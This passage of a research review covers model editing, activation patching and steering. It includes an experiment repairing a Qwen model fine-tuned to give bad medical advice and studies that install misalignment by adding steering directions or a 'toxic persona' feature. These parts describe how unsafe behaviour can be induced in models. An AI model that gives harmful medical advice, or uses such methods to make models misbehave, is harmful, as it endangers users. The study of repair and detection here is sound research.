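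These edits were not quite as local as they sound. As Wang and Veitch describe it, the method restricts b to the chosen heads, but not a. The strength of an edit that writes through one random head can therefore still depend on all 32 heads in its layer, including any that detect false answers. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could be held constant instead, and testing this would show how much the edits rely on other heads. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be special in how they affect the probabilities of fixed answers.

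A successful edit is still evidence about location only if the same edit would probably have failed elsewhere. In the single-head test, the edit worked at about one in five randomly chosen heads. Suppose that one head in the model encodes truthfulness and that editing it would certainly work. A success at a given head then multiplies the odds that it is the right one by at most about five. For a head picked at random from 1,024, the odds would rise from 1:1,023 to about 1:213. A researcher may have other reasons for suspecting a particular head, but those reasons would supply most of the evidence.

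A better test would put equal effort into editing other locations and show that those edits fail. Another option is to restore a component's original activations, as Haseeb and Tahir did with attention heads in models trained on harmful advice. This procedure doesn't train any component to produce good answers, so restoring a random head can do little to override behaviour that arises elsewhere in the model.

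### Three questions about location

The place where a model reads a fact from is easily confused with the places where a developer can change its answer and the place where a change does least harm, but these can all differ. Tracing is meant to find where the model reads the fact from. A successful edit shows only that the answer can be changed at that location. Finding where a change does least harm requires comparing side effects across locations. Similarly, the components that change most during LoRA fine-tuning need not be the ones that produce the new behaviour.

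Guo and colleagues reply to Hase and colleagues that the outcome of editing depends on how one locates a fact. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, they searched for the layers that look up an athlete's sport. They trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to assign a different sport to 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they also edited components chosen by causal tracing, the same number of randomly chosen weights, and the whole model.

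On multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any of the others. When the models were retrained on half of the athletes' true sports, those edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20 per cent of the removed knowledge about the other half, while those edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent. A probe could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, so the old fact was still there, as in the example where "Paris" outweighs "Seattle".

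These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether the new answer appeared, while Guo and colleagues also measured whether the old one had gone. Guo and colleagues used the same lookup layers for every athlete, so their results support choosing good layers for a whole class of facts, not tracing each fact separately.

The advantage was smaller in the task that reassigned every player of one sport to golf, where most choices of location did about equally well. The retraining test also worked for only one task, because in the golf task a model could infer the remaining answers from those it had relearned, and with CounterFact no edited model relearned anything useful. The evidence that edits at the lookup layers last longer therefore comes from a few dozen athletes.

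Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, provide the clearest evidence that edits at almost any location in a model can change its answer. They tested 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B, five in each of its 32 layers, and taught the model 1,000 facts at each one. After edits at nearly every location, the model answered the trained questions almost perfectly. It answered rephrased questions best after edits in the early layers, with a smaller peak in the later ones. Edits to a single feed-forward matrix in the later layers best preserved general abilities such as mathematics and translation. Two other models showed broadly similar patterns.

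The training procedure also had a large effect. Earlier studies had trained on one fact until the model learned it and then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in ordinary fine-tuning. For one method on LLaMA3-8B, this change alone raised the success rate from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent. A low success rate could therefore easily be due to the training procedure, even when the edited location is suitable.

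They then chose one location for each model, favouring locations that preserved general abilities. They used this approach to teach 100,000 facts to a model with 72 billion parameters. It correctly answered 99.8 per cent of the trained questions and 57.6 per cent of the rephrased ones, and its score for general abilities fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. The choice of location clearly mattered, but Yang and colleagues made it by comparing the results of trial edits, not by tracing where the facts were stored.

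*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiNE, a method that selects individual neurons to edit instead of layers. It ranks neurons by multiplying each one's value at the last token of the prompt by how much its output raises the score of the current answer, then edits the top-ranked neurons, about 20 for each fact. In LLaMA-2, this changes around 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME. Most of the chosen neurons are in later layers than the ones ROME edits, yet both methods change the answer.

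Pan and colleagues paid particular attention to whether an edit changed other facts about the same subject. After ROME changed the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, LLaMA-2 also output a birthplace for her in what is now the Czech Republic. After the same edit with FiNE, it still output Seattle. Pan and colleagues also repeated the edits with random neurons to see how much the choice of neurons mattered. All figures in the table are percentages.

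| Model | Edit | New answer given | New answer given for an alias of the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J | FiNE, random neurons | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| LLaMA-2 | FiNE, random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
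| LLaMA-3 | ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| LLaMA-3 | FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| LLaMA-3 | FiNE, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

Pan and colleagues attribute FiNE's advantage over ROME to more precise localisation, but the table only partly supports this. Editing random neurons preserved other facts nearly as well as editing the chosen ones, so most of that advantage probably comes from changing only a few neurons. In GPT-J, however, some of the edits to random neurons failed, and a failed edit leaves other facts unchanged. Choosing the right neurons mattered more for aliases, where it added between 11 and 30 points. FiNE also made the models' writing more repetitive than ROME did, especially when it could edit the last few layers.

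For a developer, trying several locations and measuring the results seems more reliable than editing the location that tracing identifies. But Yang and colleagues' measures would not detect an old fact that remains beneath a new one. An edit in a late layer may do little damage to other abilities because it leaves the earlier lookup intact and only overrides its result. If so, the location where editing does the least harm may also be one where further training can easily restore the old answer. Testing this would require applying Guo and colleagues' retraining test to edits at each of Yang and colleagues' 160 locations.

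## Repairing a bad-medical-advice model with 17 attention heads

A developer can copy back what a component computed before fine-tuning instead of writing something new into it. In August 2026, a researcher posted an exploratory experiment that did this to a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model removed nearly all of the unsafe answers. The researcher also tried to make the original model unsafe by adding a single direction, but mostly failed.

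The method has two predecessors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced activation patching between a fine-tuned model and its original. It studied only one task, tracking entities in a text, and found that three fine-tuned models still used the original model's circuit, with some extra components.

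### Searching 1,008 units

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, or 784 heads. The researcher also split each layer's feed-forward block into eight slices of 2,368 neurons, giving 224 slices and 1,008 units in total. To patch a unit, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the bad model's values for that unit with the clean model's.

The researcher first ranked all the units by how much LoRA had changed their weights and kept the top 200. The researcher then patched each of these separately and scored the model on multiple-choice medical questions. The score was the logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. Units that scored far above the median were then tested on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch any that damaged the model generally. Finally, the researcher added the remaining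 units one at a time, keeping each only if the medical score improved and the science score stayed within a set limit.

The search stopped at 17 heads in layers 12 to 19, with no feed-forward slices. Patching them raised the medical score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. It also raised the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Science accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, so the patch did no visible damage, but a purely medical repair should not have changed the science score. Some of the medical gain may come from a general change in how strongly the model prefers correct options.

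### Thirty-six written answers

The researcher therefore had the models write answers to 36 new medical questions. A language model rated the shuffled answers with no indication of which method had produced each one.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
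| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

With the heads copied, the model based a child's dose on body weight instead of recommending a flat 500 mg, and treated chest tightness after one flight of stairs as a possible heart problem. Putting three example answers in the prompt also worked surprisingly well for a method that needs no access to the model's weights or activations. The difference between 27 and 23 safe answers could easily be chance, but the difference between one unsafe answer and nine is less likely to be, since two equally reliable methods would differ by that much only about once in 70 comparisons.

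The multiple-choice score did not predict these results well. The safety prompt scored slightly higher than the example answers (12.7 against 11.7), but the examples produced more than twice as many safe answers.

The researcher repeated the experiment on a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model with the same kind of training. At first the search kept only five units and the model barely improved, because the limit on changes in the science score had been tuned on Qwen and was too strict for Llama's smaller scores. After the researcher tried 13 settings, the search found 14 units. Copying them raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for clean Llama. On the same 30 questions, repaired Qwen gave 25 safe answers and clean Qwen gave 22, which suggests that differences of about three answers are within the noise. Each result comes from a single random seed.

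Anyone who can make this repair already has the clean model and could use that instead. The researcher replies that a fine-tune usually teaches something worth keeping, and that copying only a few heads from the clean model would preserve it. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because bad medical advice was all that this fine-tune taught, and the repair removed it. ARC-Easy can't be used to detect the loss of a newly learned skill, because the clean model already does well on that benchmark, and so would a model "repaired" by replacing every unit.

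Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, provide some indirect evidence. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, using a separate copy for each task, then exchanged caches between each fine-tuned copy and its original. A cache holds the keys and values that attention heads have stored for earlier tokens. With the original model's cache, the fine-tuned models mostly lost their misalignment and habits such as always answering in German, but generally kept skills such as converting Georgian spelling into pronunciation. When the exchange also covered the answer's tokens, performance on two skills fell, and for one of them 17 to 41 per cent of answers collapsed into repetition. Because each copy learned only one task, it remains unclear whether one model could lose a bad habit and keep a new skill.

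The 36 questions also cover only medicine, the subject of the training, so they don't test whether the repair stops harmful behaviour on other subjects. Haseeb and Tahir tested this by restoring five heads in a smaller Qwen model, and more than half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained.

### Removing a direction and adding it

For the single-direction repair, the researcher took the direction of the mean shift on medical prompts, removed it from the bad model and, separately, added it to the clean one. They tested both changes on 15 questions, using a random direction of the same length for comparison.

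| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bad model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the direction helped but did not fully repair the model. Adding it to the clean model appeared to work completely on the multiple-choice test. A vector half as long as a typical activation at layer 15 reduced the clean model's score from 25.1 to −0.2, while the random vector reduced it only to 19.9. However, adding the direction produced only one more unsafe answer than adding the random one.

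A score near zero means that the model had no average preference between the safe and unsafe options. That is still far from preferring the unsafe option, and even further from generating bad advice in free writing, where the model isn't given the bad advice as an option to choose.

The written answers don't rule out that the direction can install the behaviour, though, because two unsafe answers out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as high as 40 per cent. The gap between 9 and 12 safe answers is also weak evidence of an effect, since a gap at least that large would appear over 40 per cent of the time if the direction had no more effect than a random one. The researcher reports written answers for only one strength of the added vector, chosen because it separated the real direction from the random one most clearly on the multiple-choice score.

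The researcher attributes the asymmetry to LoRA leaving the original weights frozen, so the safe behaviour is still in the model but overridden. A repair only has to make the safe behaviour dominant again, whereas installing the bad behaviour would require a compact change to add, and fine-tuning may not have created one.

The asymmetry could also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the safe answer leads by 10 points in the clean model, and fine-tuning lowers that lead by 12, so the unsafe answer leads by 2. One direction accounts for 4 of the 12 points. Removing it from the bad model puts the safe answer 2 points ahead, but adding it to the clean model only cuts the lead from 10 to 6. The direction shifts the lead by 4 points both times, but only removing it changes the answer. This is true however many directions account for the other 8 points.

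Research on other features suggests that removing a behaviour and installing it can depend on different parts of a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" autoencoder feature in GPT-4o that did both. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned versions. Unlike the medical direction, however, this feature had passed a screen of 1,000 candidates for their ability to cause misalignment, so it was bound to be good at that.

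OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined features that became less active after training on bad advice. Strengthening some of them realigned the fine-tuned models, but weakening many of the same features in the original model hardly misaligned it. OpenAI calls these features protective, as distinct from features that drive misalignment. A mean shift can include changes to both kinds. If the medical shift consists mostly of weakened protective features, removing it would help and adding it would do little, which is what the researcher saw.

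Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found that how strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well it suppressed misalignment. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feature that caused the most misalignment did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models across subjects.

Cao and colleagues made clean models comply with harmful requests by adding amplified mean shifts. Their vectors included one from a fine-tune on bad medical advice. The failed installation, a weak result at one layer of a different model, is compatible with their result. They usually steered several layers at once and measured a different behaviour, and their results depended heavily on which layers they chose. At the same strength, an insecure-code vector produced 105 harmful answers out of 313 when they added it at layers 22 to 25, but only one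 when they used just layers 24 and 25.

Copying the bad model's 17 heads into the clean model would test the asymmetry more directly. The researcher says that success would change their mind, but doesn't report trying it. The comparison is therefore between a repair that uses 17 heads and an attack that uses one direction.

Loos and Eberle ran a reverse transfer, but with caches instead of selected heads. When clean Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers with the cache of a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.8 per cent of them were misaligned, compared with 7.2 per cent for the fine-tuned model and none for the clean one. A broad enough transfer can therefore install much of the behaviour, which counts against the idea that this kind of fine-tune is easy to undo but hard to reproduce. The researcher would also change their mind if a fully fine-tuned model were equally easy to repair. On this point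 Loos and Eberle's results tend to support the researcher's view, since fully fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on their caches.

### Changed weights and readable traits

The units that LoRA changed most were not the ones that improved the answers most (rank correlation −0.167). The researcher takes this as a sign that fine-tuning built no new mechanism, and concludes that choosing units by how much their weights changed picks the wrong ones.

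Among the 200 units with the largest weight changes, the size of the change was a poor guide to a unit's behaviour score, but it may still have been useful for excluding the other 808 units. The search kept only those 200, about a fifth of the total, so all 17 heads came from that group. The other 808 have no behaviour score from this screening, so the correlation can't show how they would have ranked.

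It is also not entirely clear which weights the fine-tune changed. The researcher describes it as a rank-1 update to feed-forward output matrices. If LoRA had changed only those matrices, in every layer, the 224 feed-forward slices would have filled all 200 places and no head could have been selected. Loos and Eberle, who follow the recipe of the team that made these models, use rank 32 and update the attention matrices too. The models in this experiment were probably updated the same way.

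Even with an accurate map of the weight changes, we shouldn't expect it to closely match the heads that repair the behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning changes only a feed-forward block in layer 5, and a head in layer 14 carries the result to the position where the model writes its answer. Copying that head's output from the clean model would repair the behaviour, although the head's weights never changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly treats components with large effects under activation patching between models as candidates for gathering and routing information, and patches weights to look for the source.

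This matters for the researcher's plan to build the repair into the weights, so that the clean model doesn't have to run alongside the repaired one. Restoring the original weights of the 17 heads might do much less than copying their outputs from the clean model, because the heads would still receive activations that fine-tuning had altered in earlier layers.

A second part of the experiment found a similar mismatch for personality traits. In an earlier post, *linear probes tell you where quantization will hurt*, the same researcher had predicted that storing weights with fewer bits does most damage where a probe detects a signal best. To test this on traits, the researcher used pairs of system prompts, without fine-tuning, to switch sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking on and off. Probes separated the two conditions best at layers 20 and 21. The researcher then compressed the weights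 of one layer at a time to 2 bits and checked which traits degraded more than performance on science questions.

Only sycophancy did, and compressing the attention block at layer 14 reduced it by 25 percentage points more than the science control. The researcher estimates a gap of about six layers between where a trait is readable and where it matters. But compressing the feed-forward block at layer 18 had a slightly larger effect, 28 points, and that block is only three layers before the probe's peak for sycophancy, so the size of the gap depends on which block is used to measure it. Some gap is unsurprising, because activations accumulate from layer to layer.

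### Whether a wider repair works better

Among the methods that intervene inside the model, targeting 17 heads worked better than targeting one direction, which worked better than targeting one crosscoder feature. The researcher concludes that removal works better when it is spread more widely, because many weak contributors together sustain the behaviour. In the search, most units had almost no effect by themselves, which offers some support for this conclusion.

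The three methods also differ in ways other than their spread. Copying heads gives the bad model information from the clean model about each question, whereas removing a direction adds none. A head in Qwen2.5-7B outputs 128 numbers, so at every token the repair imports 17 × 128 = 2,176 numbers from a model that is computing a safe answer. The researcher also chose the heads by their effect on medical answers, while the direction came from a subtraction and the crosscoder feature from training that took no account of behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* explains that standard crosscoders often miss narrow fine-tunes, and here none of the features passed the threshold for belonging to the bad model. The last row of the table may therefore show only that the search for a feature failed.

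Spreading a repair across the model isn't enough by itself, because 17 random units cover just as many parts of the model and raised the medical score by only 1.5 logits. Changing a single feature can also work well if it is the right one. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the same two original models on another set of bad medical advice, then steered each with one feature. Strengthening a feature for safety warnings in Qwen reduced misaligned answers from 20.7 to 2.5 per cent, and strengthening one for claims to be an assistant in Llama reduced them from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. OpenAI used one feature in GPT-4o to reduce misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in all its misaligned models. That feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

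These results don't refute the researcher's reading either. Vetter and colleagues tested around 30 features per model on eight open-ended questions and highlighted the best. They measured misalignment on general subjects, so a model that stopped recommending crime might still give a child the wrong dose. Correcting the bad advice a model was trained to give may require changing more of the model than correcting the general misalignment that came with it.

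To test whether spreading the repair over more components helps, a researcher would have to vary only the number of directions or heads. One could copy the clean model's values into the bad model along the main direction of the shift, then along 4, 16 and 64 directions, and have a judge rate the written answers each time. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied values the other way, from the fine-tuned model into the original, on a task where fine-tuning had improved accuracy. Copying along 16 directions at one layer recovered 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. If 16 directions were also enough to repair the medical model, the advantage of the 17 heads would come more from copying from a clean model than from spreading the repair over many components.

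Wider interventions can also do harm in more ways, as the personality experiments suggest. Three heads in the first layer passed the science check, but switching them off one at a time reduced agreeableness from 99 per cent to 51, 57 and 82 per cent. When the researcher switched off 17 units to weaken sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together, psychopathic answers rose from 9 to 35 per cent and narcissistic answers from 20 to 36 per cent. These figures come from about 150 two-choice questions per trait, a format that had already given misleading results for medical advice. Still, the science check alone would not have revealed these increases, which the researcher noticed only because they were also measuring traits they had not meant to alter.

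## Steering across fifty behaviours

Most cases so far concern one behaviour or a few related ones, so they can't show whether a cleaner direction generally makes a behaviour easier to control. Bas and Novak (*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, 2025) come closer to testing this by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, using the same method for each.

For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They computed the steering vectors from average activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. For comparison, they simply told the model whom or what to imitate.

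| Category | Example | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results were mixed for the fifth category, style. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than a prompt at making the model write in capitals. Bas and Novak also describe fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

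Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone. This fits the earlier results on replacing instructions, where a single vector was better at changing the manner of an answer than at supplying a specific detail. But they steered at only one layer, and another layer might work better for impersonation.

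The ranking of the categories is also uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded at lower strengths. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the table, and Bas and Novak don't explain the discrepancy.

In most categories, the trait score rose with steering strength, peaked at a low or moderate value and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted answers scored about 88 and 80. The steering averages seem to include strengths well past the peak, so a well-chosen strength would probably do less damage. Still, a high trait score doesn't mean an answer is usable, since a model can sound very extraverted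 while ignoring the question.

### Whether a better separated direction steers better

Bas and Novak expected vectors with a larger separation between positive and negative examples to work better. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

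It is unclear what they measured, however, because they define separation between the two sets of examples as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. The second seems more likely. Their regression slope of −0.055, combined with the correlation, implies that separation varied about 0.8 times as much as the steered trait scores, as we might expect if both used the same 100-point scale. If so, the test has little to do with the geometry of activations.

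Concentration depends on the lengths of the individual differences between positive and negative activations as well as the length of their average, μ, so even the distance between average activations (the separation), which is just the length of μ, would not measure it. Suppose μ has length 10 for one behaviour and the average squared length of the differences is 400, while for another behaviour the figures are 4 and 20. The first behaviour has the larger separation, but the squared length of μ is only 25 per cent of the average squared length of its differences, compared with 80 per cent for the second.

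Another of Bas and Novak's experiments shows that a shorter steering vector can work better. As they added examples, the average activation difference shrank, yet steering improved, and the model could be steered more strongly before its answers collapsed. Random noise could explain this. Suppose the true difference has length 3 and each example adds noise with a squared length of 400. An average over 10 examples has a squared length of about 9 + 40 = 49, of which 18 per cent lies along the true direction. With 100 examples, the squared length is about 9 + 4 = 13, and the share rises to 69 per cent. The vector's length falls from 7 to 3.6, while its direction becomes much more accurate.

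Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used measures closer to concentration and found that these did predict success. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. For every question, they took the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the activation for the answer that doesn't. They averaged these differences to get the steering vector.

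Their first measure is the cosine between each difference and the steering vector. If every difference is scaled to length 1, the average squared cosine equals the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along the vector. The second measure compares the gap between the two groups' average activations along the vector with the spread within each group. For example, groups whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 10, but groups only 4 apart hardly overlap if each has a spread of 1.

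Datasets that scored higher on either measure showed larger steering effects and had fewer questions on which steering made the intended answer less likely. Steering had this opposite effect on about a third of all questions, and on 3 to 50 per cent of those in individual datasets.

This is the best evidence here that a cleaner direction makes steering easier, but it comes from one model and covers only the scores of two possible answers. In the bad-medical-advice experiment, a vector that greatly changed such scores hardly changed what the model wrote. The answer format alone could also produce this relationship. If "Yes" were usually the matching answer in a dataset, the differences would point in similar directions because each contained "yes minus no", and the vector would easily make "Yes" more likely whatever the behaviour was.

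A behaviour can also have several directions that work. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt and found that they performed similarly, although the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun argues in a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that steering fails when a behaviour has a non-linear representation that one added vector can't approximate. That is plausible, but a behaviour represented linearly along several directions would also produce scattered differences.

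Signals recorded during steering can also help predict its success. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) used the spread of next-token probabilities, attention patterns and the movement of activations towards the target concept's vocabulary. In Gemma 2 models, these signals explained 47 or 54 per cent of the variation in steering quality, depending on which language model judged it. Jafari and colleagues tested only nine concepts and don't describe holding any out, so predictions for a new concept may be worse.

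### The cost of stronger steering

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, examine whether weight changes involve the same trade-off between the trait and the quality of the answer. They describe steering, LoRA and the tuning of a single weight matrix with one formula. If a step in the network computes Wh + b, each method changes its output by

Δh = m(ΔW h + Δb),

where m is the strength. Steering changes only b, LoRA changes only W, and tuning the whole matrix can change both.

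To measure the trade-off, Xu and colleagues gave each question two matched answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities p and n, then

preference = log(p/n), and utility = log((p + n)/(1 − p − n)).

Suppose p is 0.06 and n is 0.02, so preference is 1.1 and utility is −2.4. If strong steering then lowers p to 0.03 and n to 0.001, preference rises to 3.4, although the answer with the trait is half as likely as before, and utility falls to −3.4. Utility is a crude measure of quality, because a fluent answer in different words counts as a failure.

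For all three methods in both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push activations outside the region that later layers can handle. Curves based on this idea fitted most of the data with R² above 0.95. But the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, and the experiments don't measure how far activations are from that region, so the close fit only weakly supports the explanation.

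The comparison between methods is more useful for judging how concentrated the changes are. Xu and colleagues trained each kind of change with SPLIT, their method for strengthening a trait while keeping both matched answers likely. The table shows scores out of 2 on ten concepts from AxBench. The overall score combines how well the answer expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the request.

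| Change | Gemma, concept | Gemma, overall | Qwen, concept | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |
| LoRA | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| Whole weight matrix | 1.85 | 1.62 | 1.70 | 1.43 |

The test used only 80 questions, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. Restricting the change to one direction didn't reduce control over these concepts, but it gave no clear advantage over LoRA either.

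The method used to find the vector mattered more. On a two-choice test of psychopathic tendencies, a vector computed by subtracting average activations raised accuracy from 50 per cent to only 53 in Gemma and 55 in Qwen, while vectors found by training raised it to between 88 and 99 per cent. A single direction can therefore be enough to control a behaviour even when subtracting averages fails to find that direction, so some of Bas and Novak's failures may be due to how they computed their vectors.

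A vector's effect was also easier to predict on new inputs. Xu and colleagues fitted their preference curves on training examples from AxBench and applied them to unseen ones. R² was between 0.65 and 0.80 for vectors, but between −0.56 and 0.74 for LoRA. For whole matrices, it was always below −1, which is much worse than always predicting the average. Since a vector adds the same thing to every input, a strength chosen on some examples is more likely to suit others. This predictability is a practical advantage of a concentrated change, even if it doesn't make the change more effective.

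### Steering three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of coherence to steering the residual stream, where information about the trait is mixed with everything else. They searched Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for the components that produce six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour.

They computed separate vectors for the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. In each model, the direction of a trait in the residual stream changed sharply at one attention block and then stayed nearly the same up to the last layer. Within that block, they scored each head by the dot product between its contribution and the vector for the whole block. The same three heads scored highly for all six traits.

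Izawa and colleagues then steered at several places, adding the vector to bring out a trait when the prompt was neutral and subtracting it to suppress the trait when the prompt asked for it. The second case tests whether steering can remove a prompt's effect while the prompt is still there, which the earlier studies of instructions did not test.

The scores below, out of 100, show how well each method controlled the trait while keeping coherence at 80 or more. A higher score in the last column means stronger suppression.

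| Place of steering | Adding humour, Qwen | Adding hallucination, Llama | Suppressing humour, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Residual stream after the attention block | 29.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 | 100.0 |

Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening a harmful trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination).

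But this comparison is less about location than it appears. Adding a fixed vector to a head's output adds that vector, multiplied by the head's output matrix, to the residual stream. Steering three heads in these models is therefore exactly equivalent to adding one particular vector to the residual stream after the attention block.

At a given layer, the methods in the last three rows of the table differ only in the vector they add. The residual-stream vector includes what every earlier layer contributed to the difference between the prompts, while the last vector keeps only what the three heads contributed. The results suggest that identifying the components behind a trait can help find a better direction. They don't show that the residual stream is the wrong place to steer, or that the intervention involves fewer directions.

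Izawa and colleagues tested whether the heads are necessary by switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen while the prompt asked for a trait. The trait score fell sharply, but not when they switched off random heads instead. However, they switched off heads from three layers in turn, so the experiment doesn't show that three heads alone are responsible. They found such heads in several layers of two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B.

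They also found that a standard benchmark could miss the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ordinary residual-stream steering lowered scores by no more than 0.5 per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made written answers incoherent. One reason may be that they steered only response tokens. If the answer is a single letter, the model chooses it before there is any response token to steer. This supports a warning in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that many studies underestimate how much steering harms performance.

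### Suppressing the wrong answers

Steering can also improve a score by changing outputs unrelated to the fault. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues used steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. It suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones.

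An invented example shows how an overall score can hide this. Suppose a model chooses a stereotyped answer 50 per cent of the time, one that contradicts the stereotype 30 per cent and an irrelevant one 20 per cent. After steering, it contradicts the stereotype 40 per cent of the time. That would look like progress even if all 10 extra points came from irrelevant answers and the model still gave the stereotyped answer 50 per cent of the time.

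More favourable results on bias are therefore hard to interpret from overall scores. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues report in *Shifting Perspectives* that steering vectors improved average scores by 12.8 per cent on BBQ, the bias benchmark used to tune them, but by only 1 per cent on StereoSet, another benchmark. The vectors also lowered MMLU scores less than three other methods did, but Izawa and colleagues found that a stable MMLU score doesn't rule out damage to written answers. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, addresses part of the problem by measuring the targeted behaviour separately from others that might change with it.

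Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they vary mostly along a few directions. Unrelated behaviours would then share more of those directions, so a vector aimed at stereotypes would disturb other answers too. If so, concentration could make correction harder, but the concentration would be in the activations themselves, not in the shift caused by fine-tuning. One could test this by measuring the overlap between the bias vector and the directions used by unrelated answers, before and after fine-tuning. Developers usually need to correct models that have already been fine-tuned, so a vector that works well in a pretrained model should be tested again in the model they intend to repair.

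## Corrections before, during and after further training

Fine-tuning can change how well a correction works, so it matters when developers make one. They can constrain the fine-tuning that would cause a fault, stop it early, or retrain the model afterwards. They can also edit the weights, but later training may undo the edit.

### Removing directions during training

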